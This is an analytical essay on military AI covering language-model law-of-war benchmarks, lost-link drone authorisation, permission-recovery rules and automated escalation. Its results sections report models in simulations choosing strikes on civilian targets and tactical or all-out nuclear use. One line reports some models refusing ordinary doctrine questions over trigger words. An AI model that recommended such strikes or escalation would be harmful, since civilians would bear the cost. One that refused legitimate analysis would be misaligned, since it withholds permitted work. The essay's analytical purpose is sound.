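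In *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models recommend a course of action in 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. The scenarios test how models handle problems in the law of armed conflict, such as human shields and protected sites. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), language models play six countries in a simulated air conflict and choose from a fixed menu of actions that includes strikes on hospitals and refugee camps.

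| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | 21, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 Mini | Average accuracy between 81.1% and 95.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 9, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Violations in 8% to 69% of the decisions where a legal constraint applied |
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 | At least one strike on a civilian target in 16.7% to 66.7% of simulations |

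The high scores on the multiple-choice test show that many models have learned published US doctrine. The questions did not include the relevant rules, so the test measured what the models had already learned. In an operation, a model would have to apply newly issued rules that are usually secret. Johns and colleagues also found that models were better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values. A few models refused to answer some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters.

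Rare errors add up in Drinkall's simulations. Each simulation has 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, or about one in 280 choices, yet it struck a civilian target in one simulation out of six. LLaMA-3.1 did so in two out of three. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test made up of single questions could miss a change that develops over time. However, the models chose from a menu that included targets no lawful planner would propose, and they were acting as governments rather than as weapons under ROE.

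Li and colleagues found that most violations came from failing to recognize a legal constraint. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering improved compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a small computer. This lowered compliance, and at the lowest precision tested, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. The checkpoint experiment also used small models compressed to four bits, but with different tasks and compression methods.

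The exact rankings in this test are uncertain. Three language models scored the answers, and all three were also being tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the three judges agreed with human experts between 85% and 93% of the time. With that much disagreement, it is hard to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6, at 92% compliance, did better than GPT-5.4 Pro, at 88.5%. The paper also dates all its tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so its account of the testing contains at least one error. These problems are unlikely to explain the much wider gap between the large and small models.

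These tests do not establish that newer models are consistently better. In the multiple-choice test, three successive versions of Claude Haiku scored 93.3%, 92.1% and 93.1%, and Gemini 2.5 scored slightly lower than Gemini 2.0. A difference of about one point is only about five questions, and scores this high leave little room for improvement. In the test by Li and colleagues, the leading commercial models did best, and size made a large difference. The large Qwen3.5 model complied 79% of the time, while a small model from the same generation complied 38.5% of the time. A weapon that must run its model on board may therefore benefit little from progress in the largest models.

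### Following a rule and noticing that it does not fit

A compliance score measures whether a system follows the text of a rule. It does not measure whether the text fits the situation, or whether the system can detect a mismatch. On Wednesday, the battery at the airfield followed criteria that no longer fitted the situation, and it had no way to detect that.

Code can detect that a rule no longer fits the situation only if someone anticipated the change and wrote a test for it. The strongest reason to consider a language model for the task is that it might also detect changes nobody anticipated. Given a notice that a civil air route has reopened, for example, it could connect this to a rule about low-flying aircraft, even though the rule does not mention air routes.

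The closest available evidence is discouraging. Li and colleagues removed information from their scenarios and scored the quality of the models' tactical decisions from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40% of the information missing, and to 0.52 with 60% missing. When 40% of the information was contradictory, it scored 0.48. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. They often relied on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers, or picked one of two conflicting reports and ignored the other.

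A more direct test would give a model the battery's Monday criteria and Wednesday's notice, then count how often it held fire on the passenger aircraft. It would also need cases in which a real attacker approaches and the notice is irrelevant, such as one about an air route 500 kilometres away. Otherwise, a model that stopped firing after every notice would get a perfect score.

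## What becomes of an authorisation when the link is lost?

The airfield battery's data link was down, so neither a crew nor a language model there could have responded to Wednesday's notice. Drones often lose their links too, because they fly far from their operators and an enemy can jam the signal. Somebody therefore has to decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses contact with its operator.

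Suppose that at noon an operator sees a missile launcher parked beside a farmhouse, confirms that the house is empty, and sends an armed drone to destroy the launcher. At ten past twelve, the link fails while the drone is still on its way.

### What the drone can do next

| Behaviour | What it costs | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The launcher survives, and friendly air defences may mistake the silent drone for an attacker | Safety while the jamming lasts |
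| Wait nearby | The drone uses fuel and may be shot down, and its authorisation gets older | Time to move the launcher |
| Continue without firing | The launcher survives, and the drone cannot report what it sees until the link returns | Safety from attack but not from observation |
| Continue with authority to fire | Nobody can stop the attack if the facts have changed | Little, unless the enemy can also deceive the drone's sensors |

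Some drones have fewer options. A one-way attack drone has no base to return to, so if it does not attack, it eventually crashes or destroys itself, possibly over a village. Jamming may also disrupt satellite navigation, and a drone that cannot determine its position can neither return safely nor wait in the right place.

"Authority to fire" can also mean either that the drone may attack only the launcher the operator chose, or that it may search the area and attack any launcher it finds. In the second case, a semi-autonomous weapon becomes an autonomous one when its link fails and nobody can supervise it.

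### How fast a permission goes stale

The risk of continuing depends on how long ago somebody last checked the facts. If circumstances change at random, on average once every four hours, the risk follows a simple formula:

*chance that circumstances have changed = 1 − e^(−t/4)*

Here *t* is the number of hours since the last check, and *e* is a constant of about 2.718. The four-hour average is invented. The flight times of the three radar-hunting weapons that Scharre compared show how much the result can vary:

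| Time since the last check | Example | Chance that circumstances have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | A HARM missile's flight | 2% |
| 30 minutes | | 12% |
| 2.5 hours | A Harpy drone's search | 46% |
| 4 hours | | 63% |
| 24 hours | The longest flight of Scharre's hypothetical drone | More than 99% |

A commander who will accept no more than a 5% chance of a change would have to end the permission after about 12 minutes. This limit depends heavily on how often circumstances are assumed to change. After four hours, the chance of a change is only 15% if circumstances change once a day on average, but 98% if they change once an hour. Permission therefore needs a shorter time limit for a mobile launcher than for a radar station on a mountain.

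Not every change makes an attack wrong. The operator would still want to destroy a launcher whose crew had gone to lunch. If only one change in five matters, such changes come every 20 hours on average, and the chance of one within four hours falls to 18%. But an army may jam links to cover a move, and circumstances would then change faster than usual just when the drone loses contact.

The clock should start when someone last looked at the target, which may be long before the operator gives permission. At Minab, a recent approval relied on a record that was years old. For the drone, the clock starts at noon, when the operator checked the house, not at ten past, when the link failed.

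### An order to stop that never arrives

At 12:20 a family returns to the farmhouse. A surveillance aircraft detects them, and the operator orders the drone to abandon the attack. The order does not get through, so the drone is still operating under a permission that headquarters has withdrawn.

When a drone's link is jammed, the lack of an order to stop is weak evidence that its permission to attack still stands. Suppose operators withdraw 10% of permissions before the attack (all the figures in this example are invented). If the link loses only one message in 100 and the drone has received no withdrawal, the chance that its permission has been withdrawn is about 0.1%. If jamming blocks 80% of messages, that chance rises to 8%. If jamming blocks everything, it is 10%, the same as before the drone started listening. Software that assumes permission stands until it receives a withdrawal is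 therefore least reliable when the jamming is worst.

The operator cannot tell what has happened either. If no confirmation comes back, the drone may not have received the order, or it may have carried it out and the reply was lost, so the operator doesn't know whether to warn the family, send another aircraft or do nothing.

A permission that expires unless the operator renews it removes some of this uncertainty. If the drone's permission lasts 15 minutes from noon, headquarters knows the drone will not start an attack after 12:15, whichever messages were lost. But the enemy can then stop the drone from attacking by jamming the link for only a few minutes.

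### Does the law still require someone to cancel?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. Armed forces already have a way to carry out this duty after launch, as long as the link to the weapon works. In a "cold shift", an operator steers a guided bomb or missile away from its aim point, usually because civilians or friendly troops have unexpectedly appeared.

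Law professor Laurie Blank argues in *The Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that such duties remain when an enemy shuts down communications, satellite navigation and surveillance, but that what they require in practice changes. An attacker must take "feasible" precautions, meaning those that are practically possible, and what is possible depends partly on the equipment available. An army that has lost its surveillance drones must still verify its targets with whatever means it has left. Several states also declared, when they ratified the protocol, that they would judge a commander on the information available at the time of the decision.

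This standard is hard to apply to the drone because it is unclear when the decision is made. If the operator made it at noon, the house was empty and the attack was lawful on the information available. If it is made when the drone fires, the relevant information includes the family's return, which headquarters knew about but which had not reached the drone. Blank asks what happens when people lose their connection to an autonomous system that is already deployed, but leaves the question open.

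If the link fails unexpectedly, an operator who cannot reach the drone does not seem to have broken the duty to cancel, because nobody can be required to do the impossible. This argument is less convincing when everyone knows that the enemy jams the area every day, because the commander could have taken feasible precautions before launch, such as choosing a shorter permission, a smaller search area or a drone that holds fire when it loses contact. Blank similarly wants planners to consider what they can learn about civilians before their surveillance fails.

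Jamming can also make an attack unlawful even if nothing at the target changes. Suppose the operator approved the strike because the drone normally lands within five metres of its aim point, and the farmhouse is 30 metres from the launcher. If the drone loses satellite navigation and its likely error grows to 50 metres, the operator's assessment of the expected harm to anyone in the house no longer holds. As Blank notes, the law does not generally require precision weapons, but Germany's military manual accepts that some attacks may be lawful only with them.

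She thinks the law could weaken in two ways. Armies might decide that its rules make sense only when their technology works, and abandon them, or they might keep the rules but apply them so loosely that they protect hardly anyone. Many commanders have relied on standard procedures for estimating civilian harm for so long that they have little practice in making the judgment themselves. She recommends training them to do so without their usual equipment. This would help the operator before launch but would have no effect on a drone already out of reach.

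### The clause that left the directive

The Pentagon once had a specific rule for lost links. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and engage new targets if its communications were degraded or lost. It could then attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Under this rule, the drone could have continued towards the launcher at the farm but could not have searched for another.

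The edition now in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that clause, but other provisions preserve much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from a special review by senior officials only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone whose software starts choosing targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it normally needs senior approval before development and again before fielding. In 2012, a drone that broke the old clause also lost its exemption and normally needed the same approval, so the clause was never an absolute ban. Its removal mainly means that designers no longer have an explicit instruction about lost communications.

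Another provision requires a weapon to complete its engagement within limits, including time and area, that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. When the link is down, the drone cannot get that input, so it would have to stop. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the limit on area is new and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and space.

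But the requirement to stop applies when the weapon cannot keep within its limits, and losing the link does not by itself breach them. If the operator allowed an hour for the attack, the drone could strike the launcher at 12:30 and still comply, even though the family was in the house and the drone had not received the order to stop. To prevent this, the limits would have to include a working link or a recent check of the house.

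The Department of Defense includes jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must take into account. It adds that reducing the risk of failure to an acceptable level does not require that a weapon never engage targets. A designer could therefore defend a drone that fires without a link if testing showed that the risk was acceptable.

Another change makes a lost link more serious for some defensive weapons. Scharre explains that the old edition exempted automatic defences from senior review only if people were located with them, where they could switch off a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new edition drops this condition and also exempts supervised weapons that defend vessels with nobody on board. Their operators must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the link to the vessel fails, they cannot, and nobody is on board to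 switch the weapon off by hand.

### Drones that finish attacks alone in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the most practical experience of weapons working under jamming. Several functions are often called autonomy there, and not all of them affect who chooses the target.

The simplest is navigation. In *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, Murdoch (2026) relays a warning from the Ukrainian defence technology adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that Russia's Geran attack drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images. This makes a drone harder to divert by jamming, but does not by itself enable it to choose what to attack.

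With "last mile" autonomy, the operator flies the drone close to a target and selects it on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course if the link then fails. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, report that Ukrainian firms see this as a critical answer to Russian electronic warfare. One of them, TAF Drones, advertises a module that it says can guide a drone precisely after communications are lost, even towards a moving target.

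Some drones may also be able to find a target themselves. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that an operator can first guide a drone to the target area, where it then searches for and identifies the target by itself. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that such software compares the camera's images with examples loaded beforehand and steers towards a match, but does not understand the situation as an operator would.

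The Pentagon's definitions do not bind Ukraine or Russia, but they help to separate these cases. A drone that continues towards the tank its operator selected is semi-autonomous, while one that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the Pentagon does not count a type of vehicle as a specific target group. A homing weapon that locks on after launch can still be semi-autonomous if its crew uses it so that its sensor will probably detect only the chosen targets.

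The functions also differ in how out of date a permission can become. If the last mile takes 30 seconds, the formula above gives a 0.2% chance that circumstances have changed since the operator last looked. For a two-hour flight of 200 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, the chance is 39%. A longer flight also gives errors more time to develop. An expert told UNN that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could suffer a fault on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians, which is one reason he expects operators to remain necessary for some time.

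Even in a 30-second flight, the software may lose the target vehicle behind smoke and lock on to another. It may also miss something an operator would notice, such as soldiers climbing out with their hands up.

It is much less clear how often drones in Ukraine finish attacks alone. According to UNN, AI helps to select and recognise targets in nearly all the long-range strikes on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units show publicly. But units choose what to publish and have little reason to show a drone hitting the wrong lorry, so a high share among published strikes is weak evidence of the share among all strikes. Neither UNN's experts nor Wood and colleagues give a count of the drones in use, a hit rate or a rate of wrong attacks.

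Most of the evidence of reliability comes from manufacturers. Wood and colleagues give the example of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 images. They calculate that this would amount to less than ten hours of film and question whether it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical and 800,000 well-chosen images could contain far more information. Even so, the number of images cannot replace test results under smoke, camouflage and jamming.

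Last-mile autonomy is still a reasonable response to jamming. Without it, a drone that loses its link a few hundred metres from a tank may crash somewhere the operator would never have chosen. The case for autonomy is much weaker for a long independent search, and weaker still for a swarm of drones that coordinate with one another. Wood and colleagues worry about what an armed drone in a swarm will do if it loses contact with the rest.

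### Permission that shrinks at once and returns slowly

A jammed link often comes back for a moment and disappears again. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, independent researcher Burak Oktenli imagines a drone that has lost its link, its satellite navigation and a clear view of the target. Its software correctly reduces its permission state, so it may no longer attack. Then the link returns briefly, or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as easily as it removed it, one good reading is enough to let the drone fire.

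Oktenli proposes that an authorisation should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Otherwise, a weapon could flip repeatedly between being allowed and forbidden to fire, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Thermostats avoid a similar problem. A heater that switched on and off at exactly 20 degrees would switch constantly, so it may switch on at 19 and off at 21.

His proposal has four parts. First, the designers list the evidence that must be valid for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it. For the drone at the farm, navigation might need only a reliable position, while an attack might also need two sensors that recognise the launcher and a check of the house within the last 15 minutes.

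They then write separate rules for losing a permission and regaining it. If a required piece of evidence fails, the permission ends at once. To regain it, the drone needs evidence that stays valid for a set time, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or a combination of these.

The third part ties a recovered permission to the evidence on which it was granted. If the target track, the navigation solution, the software version or the rules change before the drone fires, the permission no longer applies. This would prevent a drone from regaining permission to attack one vehicle and using it against another. Oktenli includes the sensor image among the things that must not change, but a camera may produce 30 images a second, and a permission that ended with every new image could never be used. Whoever drafts the rule therefore has to define which changes end the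 permission.

Finally, testers try to make the recovery rule fail. They jam the weapon in pulses, give it short periods of clean data, and plot which actions its software permits at each moment. Pentagon procedures already require tests under electronic attack and in degraded conditions. Oktenli objects that they do not explicitly require testers to record the permission state over time.

An example with invented figures shows how much the second part can help. Suppose a jammed sensor produces one reading a second, each with a 10% chance of looking clean. A drone that needs only one clean reading has a 96% chance of wrongly regaining its permission within 30 seconds. If it needs five in a row, the chance falls to about one in 4,000.

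That protection works against random noise, but an enemy who knows the rule can switch off the jammer for five seconds and feed the sensor a convincing decoy. Persistence alone then offers no protection, so Oktenli also suggests independent confirmation and new input from the operator. The operator would need time to look at the target again, because pressing "renew" during a three-second link counts as new input but adds no new information.

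The proposal also depends on a complete list of evidence. If the airfield battery's list had covered only its radar, IFF equipment and software, nothing on it would have failed on Wednesday, and the battery would have kept its permission. Oktenli's scheme requires designers to write the list down so lawyers and commanders can examine it before the weapon enters service, but it has no way to detect items the designers left out.

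### Would jamming create a sanctuary?

If weapons stop attacking when jammed, an enemy can protect anything valuable by placing a jammer next to it. Oktenli raises this objection himself. He first replies that the enemy is already attacking communications and sensors, and that leaving a weapon's authority unchanged does not defeat those attacks but only "converts uncertainty into permission".

This is true, but it does not remove the sanctuary. Suppose 100 drones lose contact 30 minutes after the last check of their targets. By the earlier formula, circumstances have changed for about 12 of them. If a quarter of these changes make the attack wrong (another invented figure), holding fire prevents three wrong attacks and gives up 97 sound ones. After four hours, it prevents about 16 and gives up 84. A commander could reasonably accept the risk of three wrong attacks in 100 on an empty battlefield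 and refuse it in a city. On these figures, a blanket order to hold fire in the first minutes after a link fails would give up many sound attacks for each wrong one it prevents.

Oktenli's second reply deals with this better. He wants designers to decide in advance what a weapon may still do in a degraded state, and to remove only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A drone that may no longer attack could still navigate, keep track of the launcher, move to a better position, relay data or go to a designated area. Some kinds of target might still be open to attack if several independent sensors on board agree, while other kinds would require outside confirmation.

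On this approach, losing the link need not disarm a drone in its last mile, because the tank that the operator selected seconds earlier is still in view of its camera. A drone that has searched alone for two hours would lose its permission to attack, because that permission depends on facts that only someone outside could update. The enemy would therefore gain a sanctuary mainly from drones that have been searching alone. That would still be a real gain, because a launcher can fire while a drone that may not attack keeps watching it.

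Once the Patriot batteries in Iraq needed the Air Force's authorisation to fire, a broken link would have helped an attacker as much as a destroyed battery.

Oktenli accepts that no single recovery rule will suit every weapon. A short-range defence against many missiles needs a different rule from a drone hunting near civilians. He proposes no recovery times and reports no trials that would help designers choose them. A five-second wait makes almost no difference to a drone circling a farm, but in that time a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second travels five kilometres towards the ship or base it is attacking.

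## Can two sides that both obey their rules still escalate?

In most of the cases so far, only one side's weapon or crew was responding automatically or in haste. When two rival forces both use weapons that respond on their own, one side's defensive move can look like a hostile act or hostile intent to the other. Each side may obey its own rules, and the exchange can still escalate faster than either government can follow.

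### How permitted responses add up

Suppose countries A and B both patrol with armed underwater vehicles that carry no crew. Each country has tested its own vehicles, but never against another country's. Some of them meet just outside A's territorial sea:

| Step | Action | Why its own rules allow it | How the other side's software classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's vehicles approach and use active sonar | They may gather information on unknown vehicles | Hostile sonar, which B's vehicles may jam |
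| 2 | B's vehicles jam the sonar | Jamming protects them and destroys nothing | A hostile act |
| 3 | A's vehicles fire warning shots near the source of the jamming | They may warn before doing more | An attack |
| 4 | B's vehicles fire missiles and sink A's | They may defend themselves against anything that fires towards them | |

If each response takes five seconds (an invented figure), B's vehicles launch their missiles 15 seconds after A's first sonar pulse, before either government has decided anything. An officer at step 3 might have considered that jamming doesn't sink ships, or that a machine may not recognize a warning shot.

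Two limits found in ordinary ROE do little to stop this. Self-defence must stop when the hostile act does, but each side's response is the very act to which the other is responding. They must also keep their response in proportion, and each side may believe that it has done so. A rough formula shows how this can go wrong:

*force of the nth response = force of the first act × rⁿ*

Here *r* is the force each side uses divided by the force it has just received. If both sides matched each other exactly, *r* would be 1 and the exchange would stay level. If each side tries to match the other but its sensors overestimate the incoming force by 20%, *r* is 1.2, and the tenth response is about six times as forceful as the first act. If each side deliberately used 20% less force than it received, the tenth response would be about a tenth as forceful as the first act. Real force is not a single number,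 but the example shows that two sides can both try to respond proportionately and still escalate. Their governments would have ten days to intervene if the responses came once a day, but only 50 seconds if they came every five seconds.

### The stock-market comparison

Scharre compares this danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. At its lowest that day, the Dow Jones index of US shares was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level. Automated trading programs had reacted to one another's sales within fractions of a second, and the market regained most of the sudden loss within half an hour. Writers on military AI call the equivalent a "flash war", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* includes it among the risks that others have predicted.

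The comparison supports the point that programs that each follow a sensible rule can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, but the way the crash ended has no military equivalent. An automatic safeguard at a Chicago futures exchange paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled many trades made at absurd prices, which they could do because every trader had accepted their authority. Two hostile states have no shared authority that can pause their weapons, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

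Traders also see the same published prices, while armed forces hide their sensors and criteria from each other. But trading programs interact all day, whereas armed vehicles from rival states meet much less often, and their governments can keep them apart. The crash is therefore poor evidence of how often weapons would escalate.

### The submarine that could not reach Moscow

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, describes the incident from both sides. The submarine had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, and the temperature inside had reached 45°C. Its crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried nuclear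 torpedoes, or that its officers had permission to use them without asking Moscow.

Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to consent to a launch because he did not believe the ship was under attack. By Leys's account, Soviet procedure required his consent, so the launch could not go ahead.

Arkhipov questioned what the explosions meant, although they fitted the pattern of an attack. The same events would have met a programmed condition of "explosions close to the hull, and no contact with command". His refusal also took effect without a link to Moscow, which matters for any force that expects to lose its communications. But the others aboard were exhausted and frightened, and it was people who had come close to firing. The case is better evidence for requiring a second officer's consent than for trusting human judgment in general.

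Much of the story comes from veterans' recollections decades later, which conflict on whether the captain seriously intended to fire. Historians also disagree about whether Soviet submarines had authority to use nuclear torpedoes without an order from Moscow, and whether a standing rule required Arkhipov's consent. For both the advance permission and the consent rule, Leys relies on a 2017 newspaper article about a prize awarded in Arkhipov's honour. If the submarine had no such authority, Arkhipov may have prevented a breach of orders rather than a launch that the rules allowed.

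### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the US research organisation RAND used a wargame to examine how automated forces might change a crisis. Players commanded a mix of crewed and uncrewed systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. They changed the level of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

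Deterring an opponent can conflict with staying in control. A commander who switches a battery to automatic fire signals to the opponent that an attack will meet an immediate response, but also removes the pause in which they could recognise a false alarm. The signal works only if the opponent notices it, and a battery in automatic mode may look the same as one waiting for an order.

RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting human signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. If B's vehicles slow down and turn away, an officer may recognize an offer to end the encounter that A's software would register only as a change of course.

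One game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. The players in RAND's game knew that no one would die, and its designers decided how the imaginary systems behaved. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate a crisis far more often with language models than with human players, but the first prominent studies tested models that are now old. In a 2024 study that Stanford HAI, a university institute, summarised for policymakers, five models made decisions for invented countries. All five escalated, and the most aggressive and unpredictable was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis and found broad agreement but significant differences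 in individual actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple, non-technical changes by the user substantially reduced escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

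Payne also built accidents into the games, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and only the affected side knew the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step that an accident then raised to the maximum. Those lesser steps, a final nuclear warning and a broad nuclear campaign, were already extreme and left little room for error. An automated force that operates one step below its limit also has little room for error.

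GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found far lower rates. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions on nuclear policy, and roughly half of the underlying scenarios concerned escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in less than 2%.

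Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games and the other study counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That is only about half of Payne's 95%, so the scenarios and the interaction between the models probably matter too.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models each make the last move in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching a nuclear weapon always guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Launch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Two governments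 could therefore buy the same model, question it in different languages and receive different advice.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results differ enormously:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against another model for up to 40 turns | Tactical weapons in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state | Less than 2% of answers |
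| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

A single "escalation rate" for a model therefore means little without a description of the game. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that the game's objectives, not the model's disposition, cause the escalation. Its simulations gave the models no set goals and let them write their moves freely. But they covered only three cases with a few runs each, and the essay acknowledges that they cannot rule out another explanation, that models escalate because their training texts are full of coercion and deterrence theory.

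Models also give inconsistent answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that relied on such a model could hardly tell a rival how it would respond. The study did not collect human answers, so it cannot show whether experts would be more consistent.

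The models in these experiments acted as leaders or advisers, without ROE that permitted some responses and forbade others. The results are evidence about the advice a government might receive when deciding whether to retaliate after an exchange like the one between the underwater vehicles, but the experiments did not test the exchange itself.

### Has it ever happened?

No publicly documented case shows two automated forces escalating a conflict against each other. The argument that they could rests on a logical possibility, an analogy with markets, a human crisis, a wargame and simulations. One step in such an escalation did occur in 2003, when an F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft. But the pilot was human, both sides were American, and the exchange ended with his shot.

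Sceptics can also point out that governments often choose not to escalate. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died when his jet collided with a US spy plane, and Russian pilots later forced a US drone to crash into the Black Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* recounts both incidents as warnings, but neither led to war. Losing a few uncrewed vehicles might give a government even less reason to fight, because nobody would have died.

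This objection is strong against the idea that a machine exchange would lead straight to war, but weaker against the risk of the exchange itself, because rival forces have rarely met with both sides' weapons free to fire automatically. Even 100 such meetings without an incident would be compatible with a 3% chance of one in each meeting, since a run that long would still occur about 5% of the time. Leys, following Scharre, adds that states normally reluctant to use autonomous weapons may deploy them in a crisis to keep their own soldiers out of danger, in which case past restraint would be a poor guide to the period that matters most.

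### What care does a state owe before its machine fires?

The underwater encounter also raises the legal question of how careful a state must be to avoid responding to an attack that is not happening. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack, but it does not answer this question. Leys found only two earlier papers that seriously examined how autonomous weapons affect the law on resorting to force.

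In another scenario, A's vehicles malfunction and sink two of B's warships that are passing peacefully through A's territorial sea. In a further scenario, B secretly corrupts the data A uses to train its vehicles. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship from a third country, C, for a warship about to attack. They fire missiles at the ship, which carries 1,000 passengers, and at a naval centre on C's territory.

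Under strict liability, A would be responsible in both cases, however careful it had been. A more lenient standard excuses an honest mistake that was reasonable on the information available. The United States suggested a similar standard after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, and several other states seemed to agree. Since a machine holds no beliefs, the test becomes whether the state took reasonable care in training, testing and securing it.

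A's responsibility for the malfunction would depend on how thoroughly it had tested its vehicles. Its responsibility for the corrupted data would also depend on when B interfered. If B interfered before A's legal review and tests, reasonable checks should probably have found the problem. If B broke in afterwards, despite good security, A would have a better defence, and B might be responsible for an attack it could foresee. Both states were arguably careless in the encounter between their vehicles, because by now they should expect to meet each other's machines. A also had little justification for firing warning shots at something that was only jamming its sonar.

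Before deploying a system under a stricter standard, a state would have to demand very high reliability, let its own experts try to hack the system, and test it against systems that behave like an opponent's. The last test is the most relevant to escalation, because testing each vehicle alone could not reveal the sequence in the table. But the test is limited because A does not know B's criteria and can only guess how B's vehicles will respond.

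A legal standard also mainly assigns responsibility after an attack. C's government would have to decide within hours whether to strike back, long before any court could establish who had corrupted A's data.

### Agreements between rivals

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for unplanned encounters between their navies. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. States would agree in advance on basic guidelines for autonomous systems, procedures for sharing information, and ways to de-escalate after an accident.

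Such rules could interrupt the underwater exchange at several points, for example by forbidding uncrewed vehicles to use active sonar within a certain distance of one another, requiring them to withdraw when jammed, or banning warning shots between them. Existing agreements do little of this. According to Breaking Defense, some require precautions that uncrewed vessels cannot take, such as keeping lookouts, while others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

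China might refuse such an agreement, or sign it and ignore it. Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security tested this possibility in a tabletop game set in the South China Sea, where China and the United States had both deployed many uncrewed systems. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China did not. Shugart argues that the United States would probably program its vehicles that way anyway, and that predictable behaviour by even one side reduces the risk of accidents.

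The underwater example supports him, because the exchange continues only if both sides keep responding. If A's vehicles withdrew when jammed, the exchange would end, whatever rules B had adopted. But B would learn that it could drive A's vehicles away by jamming them. A might accept this in peacetime but not in an area it was trying to defend.

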